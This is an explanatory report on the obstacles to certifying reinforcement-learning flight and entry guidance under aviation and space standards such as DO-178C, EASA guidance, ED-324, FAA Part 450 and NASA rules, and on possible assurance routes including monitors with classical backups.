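Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the software stops correcting range if the speed is below 1,100 m/s and the navigation data is valid. Three tests are enough, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

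Engineers can disagree about how to apply the process even to conventional systems. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) further explains areas that may be hard to put into practice.

### Why the reward can't serve as a requirement

Engineers can write the same top-level system requirements for a neural network as for Apollo's guidance law, such as ending within 5 km of the target and keeping heating below 0.85 MW/m². The difficulty starts at the next level. A developer would normally split each requirement into smaller ones that a programmer can implement, but in reinforcement learning the developer writes a reward function instead.

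A vehicle either meets a requirement or doesn't, but a reward adds several terms together, so a policy can do badly on one and still score well. Carradori and colleagues' rocket policy, for example, landed accurately and gently in most respects but usually touched down too fast. A reviewer can question the terms and weights that produced this behaviour, but can't find the part of the finished network that implements any one of them. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly warned that requirements passed down from level to level may not fully describe how systems that learn from data behave.

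A reward can also omit a requirement that everyone took for granted. ReFEx's attitude controller needs guidance commands that it can follow. In a conventional project, this would be an interface requirement with its own tests. In Cadamuro's training, a smoothness term in the reward took the place of that requirement, and losses of control were more common when the term was left out.

One partial remedy is a table that lists, for each safety requirement, the reward term or training condition meant to produce the behaviour and a test that measures it directly. The table would reveal any requirement that the training doesn't address, but it wouldn't provide traceability in DO-178C's sense, because nobody could trace a requirement to the part of the network that implements it.

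The training simulator also contains requirements, because its ranges of air density, lift and starting state specify the conditions in which the vehicle is expected to fly. A reviewer would want to know where each range came from, and the 3% variation that Gaudet and colleagues used was a guess.

### Weights that trace to nothing

A neural network with eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output has 4,801 adjustable parameters. Curiosity's guidance also relied on several thousand stored parameters, but each had a physical meaning, such as the expected drag at a given speed, so an engineer could recalculate it and find a mistake. The network's parameters are harder to check because they don't have individual physical meanings.

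DO-178C classifies such tables as parameter data items, and developers have to verify that each value is correct. Nobody can say what the correct value of a particular network weight is, because a different training run could give a completely different value and an equally good policy. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer), which compares European and US policy, identifies this as one of the main obstacles, since people can't interpret the weights well enough to link them to requirements.

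The problem is smaller when the network can make only limited adjustments. If it can change a bank angle by at most 2°, engineers can write that limit as a requirement, enforce it with a line of code, and confirm it with a test. The weights remain opaque, but engineers can work out the worst effect the network could have. The network in Fabisch and colleagues' gain-tuning hybrid can similarly change each gain only by a factor of about two.

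### Full coverage from a single test

A network's code consists of loops that multiply, add and apply the same simple function to each unit, so one set of inputs runs every line. If the function has a branch, as ReLU does, that set will almost certainly make some units active and others inactive, which covers both outcomes. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore warn that one test case can give 100% coverage.

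That result is correct but of little use, because it shows that the multiplication code works, while the behaviour that matters depends on the weights. In conventional code, a line that no test has reached is a sign that testing may be incomplete, but a network has no equivalent sign that the tests have missed a region of flight.

Covering the input space instead would take too many tests. ReFEx's network has 13 inputs, and dividing each range into only ten parts gives 10 trillion cells, most of which the vehicle could never reach. Sampling whole flights keeps to states that occur in practice, but again produces only a failure rate. Formal analysis can cover a region completely, and DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, already allows it to replace some tests. Developers could therefore use current tools to earn certification credit for small claims, such as a bound on a correction, even though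 the tools can't verify a complete entry.

DO-178C also requires developers to show that software always finishes in time. A network's longest running time is fairly easy to establish, but proving an upper limit would be much harder for Palmer and Rao's optimiser, whose solution times varied widely.

### Learning after approval

An authority approves one specific design. If the developer changes the software, engineers assess what the change affects and repeat the relevant tests before the new version flies. The Citation's controller updated its model 1,000 times a second, so a 140-second trial produced about 140,000 versions, too many to review individually.

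The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, whose training ends before approval, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. Its first approvals will cover only learned systems, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. This excludes incremental approximate dynamic programming, but not a recurrent policy with frozen weights.

A developer could persuasively argue that a learning controller's approved design is its update rule, and that the changing numbers are only internal state, only if the developer could limit those numbers as engineers do in classical guidance. Orion's software, for example, revised its estimate of air density during entry, and nobody would treat each new estimate as a new program. Engineers know what a density estimate means, can limit it to plausible values and can calculate how an error would affect the flight. A learning controller would need, among other limits,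 one that prevents it from learning the wrong sign for the elevator, as happened in some of the Citation trials.

### The simulator as a development tool

In conventional development, a faulty simulator can let an error through testing. When reinforcement learning is used to train a controller in the simulator, the fault can also introduce an error into the controller itself, as a faulty compiler can introduce one into a program.

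EASA's guidance lets developers choose how much they rely on their training tools, but they must qualify those tools if they claim that the training process itself makes the model safe. EASA prefers developers to rely more on verifying the finished model. This works well for a network that recognises runways, because testers can collect new photographs of real runways. A learned entry policy is normally tested only in simulated flights, so the evidence still depends on a simulator even when the developer doesn't claim that training makes the policy safe.

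A separately built test simulator would help, especially if engineers had checked it against real flights of a similar vehicle. The detailed ReFEx simulator partly fits this description, and the coming flight will provide data for checking it. Few entry programmes will have as good a chance to check a simulator against flight data before they choose their guidance.

Developers also have to show that moving the network to a flight computer hasn't changed its behaviour. Training usually uses high-precision arithmetic, while a flight computer may round numbers differently. Small rounding differences matter more in control than in a single prediction, because each command affects the next input and the differences can build up. Comparing outputs for a list of recorded states would miss this build-up, so the comparison should include complete simulated flights.

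### Europe's rules

EASA published Issue 02 of its machine learning guidance in March 2024 and described it as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance. The document has no legal force by itself, but EASA can apply its objectives to a particular project through a certification review item, which formally records how the applicant will meet the rules.

Issue 02 covers two levels of autonomy. At Level 1 the system assists a person, and at Level 2 it can act under human oversight. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA initially intended to accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning, where each training example comes with the right answer, and to accept none at assurance level A or B. The guidance acknowledged reinforcement learning but did not fully address it.

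A learned entry policy would have fallen outside this scope because of its training method and its autonomy. Curiosity's signals took about 14 minutes to reach Earth and the descent took about seven, so nobody could have supervised the descent. EASA calls operation with little or no human intervention Level 3.

As a first step toward formal rules, EASA proposed general standards for trustworthy AI in November 2025 (NPA 2025-07). EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base this work on Issue 02, so the proposal does not cover reinforcement learning. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation.

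Proposed Issue 03, released on 3 June 2026, is the first EASA guidance to cover reinforcement learning. It also adds symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge, and Level 3 systems. EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August, and the agency still called it a proposed issue in September. It will remain guidance once final, and the rules being developed are based on the earlier issue.

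*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary of the opening chapters, describes how EASA would compensate for missing traceability. The developer declares the conditions the system can handle, called its operational design domain, and shows that it performs acceptably within them. This suits reinforcement learning fairly well, because the training simulator already requires such a declaration. For atmospheric entry, the domain might include air density within 10% of the standard atmosphere and a set of starting states.

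However, a policy's own commands affect whether the vehicle stays inside that domain. A network that recognises runways has no effect on the weather, but an entry policy that descends too deep into the atmosphere too early takes the vehicle to speeds and altitudes that few training flights visited. The declaration would therefore have to cover the states the policy can reach as well as the conditions outside the vehicle.

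According to the same summary, Proposed Issue 03 includes two ideas that could help developers. A system with no human supervisor could have an independent oversight system, which resembles run-time assurance. A system that made operations safer overall could also qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic. To qualify for the lower level, a learned entry policy would need evidence of a real improvement over classical guidance, and the ReFEx tie would not be enough.

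*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from DLR, points out that EASA does not specify which tools or processes to use to meet its objectives. Applicants are free to choose their own, but they may spend years producing evidence without knowing whether EASA will accept it.

### An industry standard that stops short

Both authorities usually rely on standards that industry committees write. SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart in aviation electronics, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), reviewed the gaps in existing standards and outlined what a new one would need.

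The resulting standard has two names, ED-324 and ARP6983. Its developers planned to publish it in June 2026, after the first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In late October, EUROCAE's list of the committee's documents, *WG-114*, still showed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The first edition of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) won't cover the controllers discussed here. It is limited to supervised learning with no changes after training, and to assurance level C or below. The committee has left reinforcement learning for a second edition. Before that, it plans to publish a report in June 2027 on the gaps between the first edition and reinforcement learning. That report will list problems, so developers will probably have to wait longer for a standard they can follow.

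The draft treats the network and the processing around it as one unit with its own requirements, and adds a development cycle for data and training to the usual one for software. Both of these should carry over to reinforcement learning. The part on data will need the most revision, because reinforcement learning has no fixed set of examples to inspect. The policy generates training data by flying, and the states it encounters change as the policy changes.

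### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA is learning from individual applications before writing general rules. An applicant with an unusual design uses an issue paper to agree with the FAA on the necessary evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace used this process for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The company submitted the network's design, operating conditions, training data, training process and test results. The FAA approved the proposed method of compliance.

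The precedent is useful but limited. The function is level D, and the pilot makes the decision. The network replaces an existing algorithm that needs more computation, so engineers can compare the network's answers with the algorithm's.

A developer of entry guidance could follow this example by training a network to copy a predictor-corrector. The training would be supervised, and every training example would have a known source. The network would save computing time but wouldn't be expected to outperform the predictor-corrector. Copying a policy trained by reinforcement learning would also make the final training step supervised, but it would only hide the problem that nobody could show the original policy's commands were right.

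The FAA also worries that ED-324 puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. It has described several characteristics for applicants to measure:

- **Precision** is how closely the model's output agrees with the expected output.
- **Behaviour** includes what the model does outside its intended conditions.
- **Expected error** is a statistical estimate of the error in use.
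- **Confidence** measures how good the calculated output is.
- **Sensitivity** is how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.
- **Completeness** is whether the data covers all valid inputs.

Sensitivity fits a learned controller well because it resembles the gain that control engineers analyse. Precision is harder to apply because reinforcement learning has no expected output for each state. A tester could compare each command with the one from a computed optimal trajectory, but this could count good flying as error. The Sun Yat-sen policy did nearly as well as its optimal examples with a different strategy, so much of its flight would be counted as error. For guidance, it makes more sense to define precision as the difference between the required and achieved result of a whole flight.

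An emphasis on the finished model probably favours learned controllers, because developers can test, bound and monitor it even if they can never explain why training produced a particular set of weights. European guidance shares some of this approach. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it calls for a quantified limit on how much performance could fall on new inputs. Testing a frozen policy on a known number of independent simulated flights gives such a limit, as long as the real dispersions match the simulated ones.

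*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US research project, evaluates methods for verifying AI and machine learning systems, including those used for autonomous flight control. It still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### Grading the evidence

One proposal for reinforcement learning in air transport sets stricter requirements for systems that are more critical or more autonomous. DO-178C already has stricter requirements for software whose failure would do more harm. The proposal adds autonomy because it affects whether a person could catch an error. A network that suggests a bank angle to a pilot would need less evidence than one that sends the same angle directly to the controls.

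The approach would help to separate the designs covered so far. It would be better to grade a policy by how much it can change before a person or a monitor intervenes. A scale based only on human supervision would group Cadamuro's network, which only corrects an onboard plan, with the Sun Yat-sen policy, which chooses the whole bank angle, because both operate without a person.

Grading determines how much evidence a developer needs, but not what kind would be convincing. At the highest grade, an authority might ask for proof over the whole flight, which no current tool can provide for atmospheric entry. Grading would then effectively ban the most critical uses. This may be reasonable for now, and it is close to EASA's decision to exclude levels A and B.

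### Building an assurance argument

A different approach is to write an explicit argument that the policy is safe enough and attach evidence to each step. AMLAS, which the University of York developed in 2021 for machine learning, divides this work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. The paper illustrates this iterative process with a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without a collision.

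For an entry policy, the top claim might be that heating stays below 0.85 MW/m² throughout the declared conditions. That claim would depend on several others:

1. The limit is right for this heat shield.
2. The simulator doesn't underestimate heating by more than a stated margin.
3. The training covered the declared conditions, and the reward discouraged approaching the limit.
4. The trained network respected the limit in tests that played no part in training.
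5. The flight computer reproduces the tested network's commands.

If the fourth claim failed, the developers would return to the third, perhaps change the reward or dispersions, and retrain the controller. They would then have to gather all the evidence for the fourth and fifth claims again.

The main advantage is that the simulator's accuracy becomes a separate claim. In simulated trials of entry policies, this second claim tends to be assumed, and results are reported only for the fourth. Writing it down lets a reviewer see that 5,000 successful simulated flights provide no evidence for it, and ask for wind-tunnel results or data from earlier vehicles.

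However, an argument can look complete and still be weak. AMLAS-RL organises evidence but can't supply a validated heating model, and two reviewers may disagree about how much evidence is enough. The demonstration on a wheeled vehicle also provides little evidence about entry, where the vehicle can't stop and its aerodynamics are uncertain.

*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (2025) divides similar work into six steps. Developers define requirements, build the algorithm and simulator, set the reward and cost functions alongside the safety requirements, train the agent, evaluate it, and compare agents to qualify one. Reviewing the reward before training is sensible because changing it afterwards means starting again. Comparing agents at the end also makes sense because two training runs can produce different policies.

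### Certifying only the monitor

A developer may be able to avoid most of these problems by certifying a monitor and backup instead of the policy. Under ARP4754, two independent parts don't both need level A if both would have to fail to cause a catastrophe. One accepted combination is level A for one part and level C for the other. With a level A monitor and backup, the learned policy might need only level C, the highest level that ED-324 will cover at first.

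An authority might not agree. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a reduction just because a learned component is part of a larger system. An independent monitor is a stronger reason, but the developer would have to show that no single fault could disable both the policy and the monitor. Shared sensors are a weakness, because one bad altitude reading could cause errors in both. The first edition of ED-324 would still exclude reinforcement learning.

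For aircraft, this seems the most practical of the proposed routes. Engineers know how to certify a monitor with a few clear rules, the backup can be an existing autopilot, and the developer can retrain the policy without changing either. ASTM International already has a standard practice for such designs, F3269. The monitor has to stay simple, though. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to decide when to switch to the backup, which could reduce unnecessary switching but would put a learned component back into the part that authorities need to trust.

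The case is weaker for entry. The backup has to be able to finish the flight, so the developer must first build and certify a complete classical guidance system. Adding a learned policy is then worth the extra work only if it does better on ordinary flights, and matching classical guidance, as on ReFEx, isn't enough. A substantial cut in propellant use or heat load might be, provided that the monitor didn't keep taking over when the policy was most useful.

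An assurance argument would still be necessary, but it would be shorter because it would mainly cover the monitor and the backup. The policy's failure rate would affect how often the vehicle needs the backup, so simulated trials could be useful evidence without having to show a failure rate as low as one per billion hours.

### A re-entry licence protects the public

Most entry vehicles never need a type certificate, so aircraft certification is an imperfect comparison. A commercial operator returning a spacecraft to the United States instead needs a licence under Part 450 of the FAA's space regulations. Varda Space Industries received the first Part 450 re-entry licence in February 2024, for a small capsule that landed in Utah.

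Part 450, as it took effect in 2021, allows an average of no more than 0.0001 casualties per re-entry among the general public, and a risk of no more than one in a million for any one person. In August 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Transportation to reconsider Part 450, so these limits may change.

Under this rule, an unreliable vehicle can still be acceptable if it flies over sparsely populated land. Suppose a failed entry over a desert would cause 0.0005 casualties on average. With a 2% chance of failure, the expected number is 0.00001, a tenth of the limit. A 20% chance would just reach the limit. Near a town, where a failure might cause 0.01 casualties, a 2% chance of failure would give an expected 0.0002, twice the limit.

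For the second site, the operator must also be able to abort the flight safely or show enough reliability if a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average. Aborting is difficult after a vehicle has left orbit because it can't avoid coming down. A learned policy is therefore easier to license for a remote landing site, and the choice of site may matter more than the details of the network.

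The failure probability for a new vehicle must account for how similar new vehicles have performed, so it can't come from a simulated success rate alone. A policy that succeeded in 5,000 simulated entries would still start with a failure probability based largely on the history of new spacecraft. After two flights, the analysis must use the vehicle's own record. These requirements are a sensible response to simulator error, and they apply equally to classical guidance.

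Part 450 also has rules for software and computers that could endanger the public. The operator must identify them, decide how critical each one is, write safety requirements, and verify those requirements by methods suited to the criticality. An independent team must test the safety-critical items, which would normally include entry guidance because it helps determine where the vehicle comes down.

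A learned policy fits more easily into Part 450 than into DO-178C, because Part 450 does not depend on tracing individual weights or reaching a particular level of code coverage. The operator must still show that the safety requirements are complete and correct, and persuade the FAA that the verification was suitable. For a network, requirements about the landing area would be easier to verify than requirements about individual commands.

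The licence does little to protect the vehicle or its cargo. An operator may meet every public-risk limit and still lose the mission, for example if the spacecraft breaks up over empty ocean. US law also largely bars the FAA from regulating the safety of people on board commercial spacecraft until 2028. Customers and insurers may well demand much more evidence than the licence requires.

### NASA's software and human-rating rules

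NASA doesn't need an FAA licence for missions it flies itself, such as Curiosity and Artemis I. A commercial capsule that carries NASA astronauts needs both a licence and NASA's certification.

NASA's software rules, NPR 7150.2D, raise some of the same problems as aircraft certification. Projects must maintain links from requirements through design and code to tests. Safety-critical software needs full MC/DC coverage, and each component's cyclomatic complexity (roughly the number of independent paths through its code) must be no more than 15.

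A network's code would easily pass the last two tests. Its three nested loops and one branch give it a complexity of about five, whether the network has 5,000 weights or 5 billion. Apollo-style guidance with many special cases would score worse, although engineers can understand it far better. NASA's technical authorities can approve exceptions to the rules, but a network would need extra evidence even where it formally complies.

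The human-rating rules, NPR 8705.2C, are stricter about software failure. A crewed spacecraft must be able to counter hazardous behaviour by critical software if that behaviour would be catastrophic. The crew must also be able to take manual control of the flight path and attitude during entry. These rules make it hard to fly a crew with a learned policy as the only guidance.

The Space Shuttle ran the same primary software on four computers and separately written backup software on a fifth, in case the first four shared an error. A learned policy with a classical backup would have similar diversity.

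### Europe's space standards

European space projects commonly use standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which become binding when a customer such as the European Space Agency puts them in a contract. In November 2024, ECSS published a handbook on developing, verifying and validating machine learning functions. The handbook contains recommendations rather than requirements, so following it doesn't establish that a learned controller is acceptable.

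The ordinary software standard still applies, and it requires full statement, decision and MC/DC coverage for the most critical software. A European project could therefore meet the coverage rule with one set of inputs and follow the handbook's advice on testing, yet have no agreed figure for how much testing is enough. The customer and developer would have to set that figure in the project's requirements.

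Late changes would be a practical obstacle under any of these systems. If engineers revise a vehicle's mass or aerodynamics a month before flight, a classical team can often recalculate a table and explain which tests the new table affects, whereas a newly trained network may need the whole test campaign again. A team using a learned policy could prepare by training several networks for different vehicle properties, testing each fully, and choosing one shortly before entry, much as Curiosity's team did with its sets of sensitivities.
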